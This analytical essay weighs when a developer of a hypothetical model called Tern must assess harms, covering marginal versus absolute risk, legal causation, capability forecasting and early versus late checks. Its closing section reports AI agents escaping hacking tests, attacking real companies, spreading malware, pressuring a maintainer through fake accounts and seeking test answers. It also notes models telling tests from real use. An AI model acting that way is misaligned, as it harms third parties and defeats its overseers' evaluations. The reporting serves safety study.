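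The idea of **a separate later decision** best fits the hiring tool, because another firm designs it and employers choose to use it. Kavanaugh's majority would probably treat it as a different project. But the public chat service's conversations with users are part of the developer's own operation, as trains are part of a railway's. When the same company plans both training and release from the start, they also look very much like two phases of a single action.

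The American version of this test fails when nobody examines the harm later. For example, if Tern's developer leaves its customers to assess discrimination, nobody may assess it for a private retailer's applicants, since the EU AI Act does not require the retailer to write an impact assessment. The Strasbourg approach is better here because it depends on whether the later decision-maker must carry out an assessment and can still refuse.

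A lack of **authority over the later step** excused the Board in Utah, but most AI developers have such authority, and it counts against them. A railway must carry oil on request, while Tern's developer has no such general duty. It writes the terms of use, chooses its customers, filters the model's answers and can close accounts, and it may keep these powers for as long as it runs the service. Under Sotomayor's principle, this much authority brings a wide duty to assess. The developer can't claim that information about misuse would be useless to it, since it could respond by changing the filters or delaying the release.

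A developer can forbid discrimination in its terms of use, but it may never see the scores that an employer's software gives to applicants. If it publishes the model's weights, it loses most of its power over what happens next. But it had full control when it decided to publish, just as the Surrey developer controlled whether the oil left the ground. It therefore makes sense to judge a developer's authority as of the last moment when it could have prevented the harm.

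A developer can also give up powers to avoid work, a problem that rarely arises with agencies. Congress decides what powers the Surface Transportation Board has, and the Board can't give them up, but a developer could promise customers never to inspect their use of Tern. Customers may have good reasons to want such a promise, including privacy, but a fair test would consider the control the developer could reasonably have kept as well as what it did keep.

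**Irreversible commitment** comes from NEPA, which at the time of the Board's statement required agencies to report any "irreversible and irretrievable commitments of resources" that a project would involve. None of the three rulings depended on those words, but the Strasbourg judges had a similar concern when they required consultation while all options were open. Exploration in Norway could meet this condition because a company that finds oil can still leave it in the ground.

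Training is different because it creates the thing that could do the damage. Once Tern's weights exist, thieves can copy them (harm 2), and an agent under test can break into another company's systems (harm 1). Deciding later not to release Tern would not undo either harm. But training isn't irreversible from the first day, since the developer can delete weights that nobody has copied.

Spending money is a weaker commitment. A company that has spent a billion dollars training a model can still legally cancel its release, much as Norway's government can still reject a plan from a company that has paid for exploration. In Norway, however, a ministry makes that decision, whereas the AI company decides whether to release a model it has itself paid to train.

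## Does a harm count if it would have happened anyway?

Suppose Tern's developer accepts that Tern could help someone make a biological weapon (harm 3), but points out that four rival models would give the same help. If so, releasing Tern may leave the world about as dangerous as before. The developer is relying on marginal risk, the risk that Tern adds. A critic might answer that Tern should be judged on its absolute risk, which includes harm that would have happened anyway.

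Marginal risk became prominent in AI policy in 2024, during a debate about open-weight models, which anyone can download. Some people wanted governments to restrict these models because criminals could use them without supervision. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues replied in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) that an assessment should establish how much danger the models add to that of existing technology, such as web search. They found too little research to say how much open models increased risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons.

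Comparing a model's harms with what would have happened anyway makes sense for a developer deciding whether to release it. Withholding a model that adds no harm protects nobody and deprives people of its benefits. Marginal risk, the risk a model adds, is also easier to measure than absolute risk. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) explains that catastrophes are too rare to estimate their absolute probability well, but evaluators can still make useful comparisons.

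Whether such a harm counts depends largely on the baseline. OpenAI's "net new" criterion compared a model with a world without frontier AI, so a developer could not discount a harm because a rival's model already made it possible. But by October 2025, at least six of the thirteen organisations with published safety frameworks also referred, explicitly or implicitly, to competitors' models. Williams and colleagues consider this unusual, and find it hard to imagine a regulator letting an airline cut its safety measures because a competitor had killed more people.

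### Five equal models

Suppose the chance of a catastrophe is 0.1 per cent a year without any advanced models. Five companies then offer equally capable models with equally good safeguards. An attacker needs only one, so the chance rises to 1.1 per cent when any one model is available and stays there when all five are.

Each company can truthfully say that its model adds no risk given the other four, but together the five models add one percentage point to the annual chance of a catastrophe. Over ten years, this raises the chance of at least one catastrophe from about 1 per cent to about 10.5 per cent, and none of the companies has counted any of that increase.

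Meta's February 2025 framework could have produced this result, because a model reached its "critical" threshold only if a threat scenario would not occur without "this particular model". Read literally, that test would keep all five models below the threshold, although Williams and colleagues say it is unclear how Meta applies it.

The Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953, is one way to divide the increase among the models. A model's Shapley value is the risk it adds when the models arrive one at a time, averaged over every possible order of arrival. Five models can arrive in 120 orders. Each model comes first in 24 of them and adds one percentage point, and in the other 96 it adds nothing. Its share is therefore 24/120 of a percentage point, or 0.2, and the five shares add up to the whole increase.

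Now suppose the fifth company weakens its safeguards, so that its model alone would raise the yearly chance to 3.1 per cent. Any of the five models could still cause the first percentage point of the increase, so each gets an equal share of 0.2 points. Only the fifth model could cause the other two points, so its total share is 2.2 points. The table also shows what happens if the other four companies then weaken their safeguards to match.

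| Situation | Yearly chance | Added by each of the first four, given the rest | Added by the fifth, given the rest | Share of each of the first four | Share of the fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All five have good safeguards | 1.1% | 0 | 0 | 0.2 points | 0.2 points |
| Only the fifth has weak safeguards | 3.1% | 0 | 2 points | 0.2 points | 2.2 points |
| All five have weak safeguards | 3.1% | 0 | 0 | 0.6 points | 0.6 points |

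Marginal risk works well while only the fifth company is careless, because it identifies the model that most needs fixing. The other four can then use it to justify becoming careless too, since the yearly chance stays at 3.1 per cent when they do. But this makes the danger much harder to remove, because all five companies then have to act to bring the chance back down to 1.1 per cent, which the fifth could previously have done by itself.

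Equal division can also make a large harm look negligible. With a hundred equal models, each share would be only 0.01 points, although the total has not changed. Shapley values are therefore a poor test of whether a danger is large enough to assess, though they might be a fair way to divide the cost of a compensation fund.

Anthropic used a better test in its February 2026 Risk Report. Besides marginal risk, it assessed what it called absolute risk, the risk the whole industry would pose if every developer had models and practices like Anthropic's. By that measure, each careful company in the example would report an increase of one percentage point, and the careless one would report three. No company would report zero, but the figures couldn't be added together because they count the same danger more than once.

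### When rivals are not substitutes

Williams and colleagues doubt the example's assumption that attackers can switch freely between models. An attacker may not know that a competing model is more helpful, or may lack the computers to run a model that is free to download. Attackers can also combine models with different strengths, so a second dangerous model may add to what they can do with the first.

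Substitution matters less for some other harms. If Tern's developer weakens its protections for users in crisis (harm 5) because a rival has done so, it exposes its own users, who were not using the rival's service. Risks of losing control can also add up across models. If five models each had an independent 1 per cent chance of escaping their developers' control, the chance that at least one would escape would be 4.9 per cent. When Tern's agent broke into a company during a test (harm 1), no rival's agent was about to do the same.

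A developer that relies on the comparison also has to know how capable its rivals' models are and how well their safeguards work. Capability can be hard to judge even for a developer's own model. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it had not yet determined whether the model had passed the capability threshold for stronger protections.

Releasing a model can also change what rivals do. In its February report, Anthropic acknowledged that competitors might train on its models' outputs, work out its methods or attract more investment because of its success. It called this a meaningful caveat to its low risk ratings, though it was unsure whether faster AI development increased or reduced risk overall. If Tern's release leads a rival to launch a similar model six months sooner, the developer can't assume that the rival's model would have been available during those six months anyway.

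### Anthropic's change of starting point

Anthropic originally promised to keep the absolute level of risk acceptable whatever its rivals did, but the promise always had an exception. In 2023 the exception covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe. From October 2024 Anthropic could also lower its required safeguards if another developer had passed a capability threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protections, because it reasoned that its own addition to the risk would then be small. The essay *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* acknowledges that readers could easily have thought the company had made a stricter commitment.

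Until February 2026, Anthropic started from strong future protections that it could relax if competitors did not match them, as GovAI's analysts explain. It now starts from weaker ones and promises to strengthen them only if other companies do so or if it has a clear lead. For example, security strong enough to stop hostile states from stealing model weights is now a recommendation for the whole industry. Anthropic did not weaken the protections it already had.

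Anthropic's main reason is the collective action problem, particularly the fear that pausing alone would leave it unable to do safety research. Another reason was that the old policy gave the company an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could require very expensive protections or even a pause.

Absolute risk remains part of the policy. Anthropic has to analyse it for every threat in a Risk Report, and to acknowledge when a model poses significant absolute risk even if its marginal contribution is small. If the company finds that the risk across the industry is high, but justifies going ahead partly on marginal grounds, it must also explain:

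- how its models and protections compare with those of its competitors;
- how that comparison affected its assessment;
- what benefits, if any, would come from keeping its models available or developing better ones;
- what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation.

Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, normally approve a Risk Report. If marginal risk plays "a major role" in the decision to go ahead, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve the report. Neither of these extra approvals seems to have been required by August 2026, because Anthropic still rated each of its main risks as low or very low.

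### What the critics say

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Thezvi welcomed the extra approval but wanted it for any substantial increase in capabilities, whatever argument the company used. That change would be useful because Anthropic itself decides whether marginal risk played a major role. The approval also applies only to Risk Reports, which don't have to come before a release.

Thezvi also noticed that Anthropic doesn't promise to delay development in the situation thezvi considers most likely, in which a strong competitor is less careful and Anthropic has no significant lead. Anthropic does promise to delay if necessary when it has a clear lead, or when all its close competitors have strong protections that it has yet to match. Under the current policy, it would also strongly consider pausing in other situations, but this leaves the decision to the company.

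GovAI's analysts largely accept the collective action argument, but they think it means Anthropic should push harder for regulation. In March 2026 they judged that its efforts fell short of what its own reasoning required. They also point out that a pause could have persuaded others that the danger was serious and prompted them to act. A calculation that holds competitors' behaviour fixed leaves out that benefit.

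In its August report, Anthropic concluded that the benefits of its continued AI development justified the risks. Many of the benefits it listed, such as stronger safeguards and support for safety laws, came from being a leading company that behaved responsibly. Thezvi saw some merit in these claims but thought Anthropic could not judge them objectively. The same doubt applies to any company that argues it should keep competing because its competitors are worse.

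### Two fires and five mines

Courts have long dealt with a similar problem. They usually begin by asking whether the harm would have happened without the defendant's conduct, a test called but-for causation. In the five-model example, each developer could say that the harm would have happened anyway.

The but-for test gives an absurd result when there is more than one sufficient cause. In the standard example, two people carelessly start separate fires, which merge and destroy a house. Either fire alone would have destroyed it, so neither counts as a cause under the test. The Third Restatement of Torts treats both fires as causes anyway, because otherwise the owner could recover nothing from either person.

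The exception can also cover causes that are sufficient only in combination. Williams and colleagues give the example of someone who works at five asbestos mines, where exposure at any two is enough to cause mesothelioma, a type of cancer. No single mine could have prevented the illness by protecting its workers. In some jurisdictions, courts would still hold each mining company liable.

AI misuse fits this exception imperfectly. Both fires reached the house, but an attacker who used Tern may never have opened a rival's model. The law generally disregards a cause that never took effect, so a gunman can't defend himself by showing that his victim was about to drink poison. By that reasoning, only Tern's developer would have contributed to the attack. The developer could still argue that the attacker would have got identical help elsewhere just as quickly, and it is unclear how a court would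 respond.

Some courts have instead divided the damages among defendants. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), women sued over cancers they blamed on DES, a drug their mothers had taken during pregnancy, but could not identify which company had made the pills. California's Supreme Court allowed them to recover damages from the manufacturers in proportion to each company's market share. This resembles a Shapley division, except that bigger sellers pay more.

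A company that weakens its safeguards to match a competitor may also damage its own defence. Williams and colleagues point out that the company could hardly call a risk unforeseeable if it had already recognised and guarded against it.

### Coal from somewhere else

Environmental lawyers call the same argument market substitution. A mining company argues that if it doesn't dig up the coal, someone else will, so its mine adds nothing to global emissions.

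A US federal appeals court rejected a version of the "it would have happened anyway" argument in *WildEarth Guardians v. Bureau of Land Management* (2017). The Bureau had approved four leases to extend two Wyoming mines that produced about a fifth of the country's coal. It assumed that if it refused, other mines would supply the same amount and power stations would burn just as much. The judges found no support for this assumption in the Bureau's evidence. They also called it irrational, because removing so much coal from the market would raise the price, and buyers would then use less. They ordered the Bureau to revise its analysis but did not cancel the leases. The US Supreme Court has since told judges to defer more to agencies in such cases, so a similar challenge might be harder to win.

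The economic reasoning applies well to mass job losses (harm 6). Suppose employers use Tern to replace 100,000 office workers, and rival models would have replaced 90,000 of them anyway. Tern's marginal effect is the other 10,000 jobs. The effect could be larger if Tern's arrival forces rivals to cut their prices, since more employers would then find automation worthwhile.

An Australian judge gave a further reason that does not depend on prices. In *Gloucester Resources v Minister for Planning* (2019), a company that wanted to open a coal mine in New South Wales argued that steelmakers would otherwise buy coal from new mines elsewhere. Chief Judge Brian Preston thought this was speculative. He added that an unacceptable harm does not become acceptable because another, hypothetical project might also cause it.

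Preston's principle is harder to apply when refusing a project would make things worse, which Anthropic fears would happen if it paused alone. A developer that relies on this argument should at least have evidence that a comparable rival exists, its safeguards are weaker, and users would switch to it. The Bureau lost in Wyoming partly because it had assumed the equivalent facts about coal without evidence.

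## When is it sound to leave a harm until deployment?

A developer can usually find out more about rival models, its own safeguards and its customers' plans just before a release than before training starts, so waiting can improve an assessment. The three arguments for waiting all have some merit, but they justify less delay than they first seem to. They are that harm depends on how people use a model, that nobody knows what a model can do before it exists, and that the businesses that deploy it know their users better than the developer does.

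### Harm depends on context

In *AI safety is not a model property* (AI Snake Oil, 2024), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that it rarely makes sense to ask whether a model is safe without specifying who will use it and where. One of their examples is phishing, in which a criminal emails someone a link to a harmful web page. The text of the email may be an ordinary deadline reminder. The malicious content is on the page, which the model is never shown, so the only way to make a model refuse all phishing requests is to make it refuse to write emails.

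Narayanan and Kapoor find the same problem in biology and disinformation. Most of a would-be bioterrorist's questions would concern ordinary biotechnology, and someone who wants to discourage vaccination can ask for accurate summaries of news stories and add the misleading context afterwards. They cite research which found that true but misleading information on social media increased vaccine hesitancy 50 times as much as false information did.

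If they are right, a developer that tests Tern alone will both miss dangerous uses and block innocent ones. It would be better to strengthen defences at the point of attack, such as email scanners. Traditional safety engineers also start from the context. They assess a self-driving car for particular roads, speed limits and weather, as McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025) point out in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*. In a 2025 essay, *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor again put the main defences against misuse outside the model and argued for making society more resilient.

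The 2024 essay is mainly about misuse, and it allows exceptions. AI-generated child sexual abuse material is harmful whatever anyone does with it, and studying the model makes sense when the worry is that people will rely on its faulty medical or legal advice. A reply from the same year, *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, argues that some precautions belong in the model and others in the product or the place where people use it, and that blanket rules against either are unhelpful. That seems right, and the original essay already accepts part of it by allowing these exceptions.

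Narayanan and Kapoor also want testers to find out early whether models can, for example, automate a whole cyberattack, from choosing a victim to hiding the traces, so that other people can prepare. Preparation takes time, so these tests need to happen well before criminals have the model. The argument about context is therefore a good reason to postpone a verdict on a particular hiring tool (harm 4), but not to postpone studying what Tern can do.

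Their biological example is also weaker than it was in 2024, when they could point out that information about pathogens was already on the internet and that the hard part was the laboratory work. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several companies added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices. A biology question can still be innocent, but developers can now learn more from testing the model itself.

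### What can a developer predict before training?

An assessment made before training concerns a model that doesn't exist yet, so the company behind Tern might spend months guarding against an ability that Tern never acquires, overlook one that it does, or cancel a model that would have been harmless and useful. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who proposed in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that companies agree on limits for training, acknowledges this uncertainty. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes the passage in which he expects further "transformative capabilities" soon, but says that he doesn't know what they will be and that developers may not be testing for them.

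Developers do have one good forecasting tool. They can fit a curve to the pretraining losses of small, cheap training runs and use it to forecast the loss of a large model before paying to train it. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text, so a lower loss is better. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan et al., 2020) showed that loss falls smoothly as developers use more computing power, more data and larger models. When all three increased in suitable proportions, loss was roughly proportional to C^−0.05, where C is the computing power. Ten times as much computing power therefore cut the loss by about 11 per cent (10^−0.05 ≈ 0.89).

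It is hard to predict a model's abilities from its loss, though. In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues listed what they called emergent abilities, tasks such as multi-digit arithmetic that small models failed almost completely and larger ones could suddenly do. A year later Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo argued that much of the suddenness came from the way researchers scored the tasks. If a model gets each step of a ten-step task right with probability p, it completes the whole task with probability p^10. As p rises from 0.5 to 0.8 to 0.95, the success rate goes from 0.1 per cent to 11 per cent to 60 per cent. Steady improvement on each step therefore looks like a jump if researchers score only the finished task.

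Both sides of that dispute matter when assessing Tern. A ten-step cyberattack does its full damage only if every step works, so the jump in harm to the victim is real. An evaluator who had measured the separate steps could still have predicted it, but it is hard to know which steps to measure for an attack that nobody has thought of yet.

### How the forecasts have held up

Forecasts of overall progress have been fairly accurate except when the trend has occasionally changed. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) introduced a way to put many tests and models on a single scale, and the research group Epoch AI tracks the best models with an index of this kind. According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best score began to rise almost twice as fast in April 2024, roughly when companies introduced reasoning models, which work through a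 problem before answering. A forecast that extended the earlier trend would have predicted only about half the progress that followed.

The blogger nostalgebraist pointed out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* in late 2026 that this was mostly a change at OpenAI. Anthropic's models had a similar break in late 2025. Each company's progress was roughly linear before and after its break, so a forecaster could have done reasonably well for years and then been badly wrong when the company changed its methods.

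Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic gave to selected organisations in April 2026, is a useful case for testing one ability, cybersecurity. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* combines about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks and puts the model around seven months ahead of the trend. Most of these benchmarks measured how well a model could exploit a weakness, so they are less informative about how well it could find one. When Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave the model a network to attack, the model carried out multi-stage attacks that would have taken professionals days. Two years earlier, the best models could barely complete beginners' tasks.

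Cyber abilities were already improving quickly, and the forecast correctly predicted that they would keep improving, but its date was off by seven months. That error perhaps matters less to a company deciding when to prepare than to a forecaster. A developer would have been ready for this model if it had planned to finish its security work a year before the forecast date, but not if it had planned to finish just in time.

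In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (4 December 2026), Jared Kaplan, now Anthropic's chief science officer, calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast a model's strength after pretraining, but warns that it doesn't reflect the reinforcement learning that follows. The table uses figures from *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an account of Kaplan's article by the Chinese technology publication 机器之心. The scores come from Anthropic's internal version of Epoch AI's index. The two companies measured loss on different data, so loss can only be compared between models from the same company.

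| Model | Company | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Anthropic | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | Anthropic | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Anthropic | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| GPT-4o | OpenAI | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | OpenAI | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | OpenAI | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | OpenAI | 0.876 | 137 |

If OpenAI had stopped any model with a loss below 0.89, it would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports Kaplan's conclusion that loss tends to give a minimum for a model's abilities, not a maximum. A developer can therefore treat a very low loss as a warning, but a high loss doesn't show that a model is harmless.

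The relationship between pretraining loss and capability also changed in 2026. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for METR, calculates that OpenAI's loss has fallen about seven times faster since early that year than it did from 2022 to 2025. METR's range for the speed-up is four to ten times, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), and general measures of capability did not accelerate to match. In the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, by contrast, pretraining improved little, so nearly all of OpenAI's progress came from other methods, according to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026).

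Computing power is the easiest thing to check in advance, because a company has to decide how much to buy, but it has become a poor guide to a model's capabilities. When the EU drafted its AI Act, pretraining used 90 to 99 per cent of a model's training computation, according to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*, but developers now also rely heavily on methods such as synthetic data and further training for reasoning. Kaplan disclosed that Anthropic had trained most of its 2026 models, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10^26 operations, the threshold in California's and New York's laws. A developer whose models all stayed below that threshold could have some of the world's most capable models without coming under either law. 机器之心 reports that Anthropic has argued since June for a threshold of 10^25.

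When a company decides to train a model, its uncertainty about the model's future skills is a strong argument for leaving harms until deployment. Tern's developer can't predict exactly which skills Tern will have from its training budget or a forecast of its loss. But the developer learns the actual loss before reinforcement learning begins and can test Tern's abilities after each round of that training, so most of the uncertainty that justifies waiting is gone well before release.

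Late tests are incomplete too. AISI's *More compute, more capability* shows that evaluators can underestimate what an agent can do if they limit the computing power it may use during a test. Bengio and colleagues write that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, which makes testing before release less reliable. A late check is usually better than an early one, but a developer that leaves every harm to the late check is relying on a test that can also fail.

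### What deployers know, and what they can check

A hospital knows which patients its software will affect, an employer knows what a job requires, and both see the complaints. Brown explains that the British government's approach to AI similarly relied on existing regulators for each sector because it judged them best placed to understand the context. In one of Brown's examples, a company builds a tool that looks for cancer in X-rays and adds another firm's voice recognition model so that doctors can dictate comments. The medicines regulator assesses the finished tool. It would be wasteful to make the voice model's developer study lung cancer before it had any medical customers.

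A deployer may know its users well but not the model. Brown warns that some companies at the end of a supply chain, perhaps small businesses, will not have the power, access or capability to deal with every risk. They need information about how others developed the model, and a way to report problems to whoever can fix them. A fault may also come from a component the deployer has never heard of. For example, researchers showed that a flaw in a widely used maths library could crash applications built on TensorFlow, a popular framework for building AI systems.

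How much deployers can learn from public documents varies enormously. Rao and colleagues' survey of model cards found that most risk sections had no real content, though it did not cover what the largest companies publish elsewhere. Article 53 of the EU AI Act now requires developers of general-purpose models to give firms that build on those models enough information to understand their capabilities and limitations. The annex that lists the minimum contents includes the model's intended tasks and the type and origin of its training data, but it does not mention results of tests for discrimination. The duty also benefits the firm that builds the hiring tool more directly than the employer that buys it.

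The employer can check some things without help, such as who gets interviews. It can't examine Tern's weights or find out why the scores changed after an update, and it may not know that the tool runs on Tern. AISI's results suggest that testing an agent thoroughly can also take a lot of computing power, which a small firm may be unable to afford.

Tern's developer runs the public chat service itself and has the records of its use. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that misuse is much easier to recognise from an account's hundreds of requests than from one request. The developer therefore has the most information about a user in crisis (harm 5) or a novice who asks about pathogens (harm 3). It may have reasons to postpone part of the assessment, but it can't hand the work to someone who knows more.

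### When is a poor early check worth having?

A simple calculation shows how good a late check has to be before a developer can safely rely on it alone. The numbers are invented. Suppose a model has a 0.2 chance of being dangerous, the harm from a dangerous model costs 100, and wrongly blocking a safe model costs 5. There are two possible checks:

- A check before training catches half of dangerous models and wrongly blocks 30 per cent of safe ones.
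- A check before release catches 90 per cent of dangerous models and wrongly blocks 5 per cent of safe ones.

Let r be the probability that a dangerous model does its harm before release if nobody stops it first.

With the late check alone, a dangerous model causes harm before release with probability r. Otherwise it reaches the late check, which misses it one time in ten. The total probability of harm is r + 0.1(1 − r), or 0.1 + 0.9r. Multiplying this by the chance that the model is dangerous and by the loss from the harm gives 0.2 × 100 × (0.1 + 0.9r) = 2 + 18r. Wrongly blocked safe models add 0.8 × 0.05 × 5 = 0.2, so the expected loss is **2.2 + 18r**.

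With both checks, the early one stops half of the dangerous models, so the expected loss from dangerous models falls to 1 + 9r. But the checks also block more of the safe models. The early check blocks 30 per cent of them, and the late check blocks 5 per cent of the remaining 70 per cent, for a total of 33.5 per cent. Blocking these safe models adds 0.8 × 0.335 × 5 = 1.34, so the total expected loss is **2.34 + 9r**.

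Adding the early check to the late one reduces the expected loss only when r is above about 1.6 per cent, the value at which 9r = 0.14. Above that value, the early check helps even though it misses half the dangerous models and blocks nearly a third of the safe ones. At r = 10 per cent, for example, it reduces the expected loss from 4.0 to 3.24.

The calculation assumes that the checks make independent errors, so a dangerous model that passes the early check is no more likely than any other dangerous model to pass the late one. It also assumes that there is no loss from running the checks or stopping a dangerous model, that the loss from wrongly blocking a safe model is the same before training as after, and that the harm is equally large whenever it happens. The table shows how the crossover moves if one figure or assumption changes.

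| Change | The early check is worth having when r is above |
|---|---|
| None | 1.6% |
| The late check catches every dangerous model | 11.4% |
| The early check catches only models that the late check would also catch | 11.4% |
| Wrongly blocking a safe model costs 20 | 40% |
| The harm costs 20 | 52% |
| The late check catches only 80% of dangerous models | 0 (always worth having) |
| The harm costs 1,000 | 0 (always worth having) |

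The third row matters in practice because it is doubtful that the two checks are independent. If the same team writes both from the same list of threats, both will probably miss the same dangers. The last row helps explain why companies' safety policies concentrate on catastrophes, since even a crude early check is worth having when the potential harm is large enough. For a smaller harm, the loss from blocking useful models soon outweighs the benefit of the check.

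A developer that gets a worrying early result can continue training with stronger security and containment instead of cancelling the model, and leave the final decision to the late check. Suppose these precautions cost 1 and prevent any harm before release. They would apply to 34 per cent of all models (half of the dangerous ones and 30 per cent of the safe ones), so their expected cost is 0.34. They save 9r, so they are worthwhile when r is above 3.8 per cent, however much it costs to block a safe model. If cancelling a safe model is very expensive, as it probably is for a frontier company, a worrying early result should usually lead to precautions instead of cancellation.

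### Four conditions for leaving a harm until later

The calculation assumes that the late check happens. If it might be skipped, because of a deadline or because each party thinks another is responsible, dangerous models will get through more often. In the example, a 1.6 per cent chance that someone skips the late check is enough to justify the early one, even if no harm can occur before release. So deferral requires **a real later decision**, which a named person or body must make before a specific event can go ahead. A general intention to monitor a model after release isn't enough.

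Whoever makes the later decision must also have the **power to refuse**, because finding a danger prevents no harm if deployment goes ahead unchanged. The Strasbourg court accepted Norway's delay in *Greenpeace Nordic* partly because the government could still reject an oil company's plans. An employer can refuse to buy the hiring tool, but it has much less power to stop using it after dismissing its recruiters and signing a three-year contract. A safety team inside Tern's developer has a similar problem if the managers who want a release can overrule its objections.

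The later decision-maker also needs the **information** that earlier parties have. For the hiring tool, that includes Tern's results on tests for bias, any known faults, and notice of updates that could change its scores. Employers also need to report the problems they find to the developer, because they usually can't retrain the model themselves. Some facts are too dangerous to pass on, such as an unpatched way around Tern's filters. If the developer has to withhold the main evidence about a risk, it should assess that risk itself.

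Finally, there must be **no serious harm in between**. In the calculation, this means r must be low, though how low depends on the size of the harm and the quality of both checks. The developer also needs evidence that r is low, and the absence of known cases is weak evidence if the developer has never looked for harm before release.

The hiring tool meets the last condition, since it can't reject an applicant before an employer uses it. Whether it meets the others depends on the customer. A city council in the EU will have to write an impact assessment once the Act's delayed rules apply, and it can refuse to use the tool. Tern's developer could therefore reasonably leave much of the work to the council, as long as the developer passed on its test results. A private retailer doesn't have to write an assessment, so the developer would need to either require one in its contract with the firm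 that builds the tool and check that it was done, or do more of the testing itself.

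## Which harms cannot be left until deployment?

A check before release can't prevent a harm that has already happened, and a later check is little use if nobody can withdraw the model. For a general-purpose model, a check can come too late in four main ways. An agent running on the model can attack outside systems during training or testing. Thieves can copy the model's weights. The model can do damage while only the company's staff are using it, including through the models it helps to build. Or its developer can publish the weights, which nobody can then recall.

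In the *Responsible capability scaling* chapter of *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety*, prepared for the 2023 AI Safety Summit, the UK government warned that merely developing a high-risk system could lead to harm if the system leaked, if someone stole it, or if something went wrong in internal deployment. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) added harmful actions by autonomous systems to the dangers that can arise before release, and several such actions came to light in 2026.

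### What the agents did

Testers often measure how well a model can hack with a capture-the-flag exercise, in which it must break into a machine on a fictional network and retrieve a secret. They switch off the public version's filters to measure what the model itself can do. This is safe only if the model can't reach anyone else's computers.

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test and entered the systems of Hugging Face, the model-sharing site. According to the blogger Willison (2026), they were trying to get the answers to the test. Anthropic then searched its own records and eventually found four incidents, all in exercises from the same outside partner. The table also includes a July test by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI).

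| Who ran the test | Model | Internet access | What the agent did |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Several models | None intended | Entered Hugging Face's systems |
| Anthropic | An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Open by mistake | Broke into outside systems after failing to abort the exercise |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.7 | Open by mistake | Attacked a real company with a name like the fictional target's, and took data |
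| Anthropic | Claude Mythos 5 | Open by mistake | Published malicious software that 15 real systems installed, then entered a security company's database |
| Anthropic | An internal research model | Open by mistake | Broke into an unrelated company's systems, then stopped after concluding that they were real |
| AISI | Claude Mythos 5 | Deliberately on | Sent malicious code to a real software project and used fake accounts to pressure its maintainer |

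AISI found no resulting real-world harm, according to eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Tightens Claude Security After Agents Access Live Systems*. The companies in Anthropic's cases did suffer harm.

Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) notes that Anthropic never intended the internal research model for general release. An evaluator who waited for a release decision would never have assessed it.

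The incidents also took a long time to find. Anthropic identified the first three in July, although the earliest dated from April. The one with Opus 4.6 happened in January, but Anthropic did not find it until August because the first search had missed some of the records. Neither of the two victims Anthropic had reached by the end of July had noticed anything. Anthropic later searched much more widely, through about 481 million transcripts, and found nothing else as serious.

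A single run is very unlikely to go wrong, but developers run these tests thousands of times. In its first search, Anthropic found three incidents in 141,006 runs, or one in about 47,000. If every run carried that risk independently, a developer making 10,000 runs would have a 19 per cent chance of at least one incident (1 − (1 − 1/47,000)^10,000). The real figure could be very different, since all three incidents depended on one partner's faulty set-up. Even so, a tiny risk per run does not guarantee that harm before release will be negligible, which is the condition the two-stage calculation set for relying on a late check alone.

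### Was it just poor containment?

If the test environments were at fault, developers need better environments rather than an earlier assessment of the model. Anthropic took roughly this view at first. On 30 July it called the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure (a fault in the model's own tendencies), because its prompts had told the models that they had no internet access.

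A month later, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) blamed both. In September Anthropic went further, saying it should not have made such strong claims about its models' beliefs based on what the models had written. It now described two faults, recklessness and a bias towards interpreting evidence in whatever way let the task continue.

Anthropic changed its mind partly because of experiments in which researchers restarted the models partway through the incidents and altered the evidence the models saw. When the researchers made it clearer that the systems were real, Mythos 5 was more likely to acknowledge possible harm but still attacked, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Opus 4.7, by contrast, attacked much less often when there were signs that nobody had authorised the attack. The internal research model had looked reassuring in July because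 it stopped by itself, but it carried on in most of the reruns.

AISI reported a similar result in October, in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*. Telling Mythos 5 that its target was a real, unrelated person did not make it attack less often.

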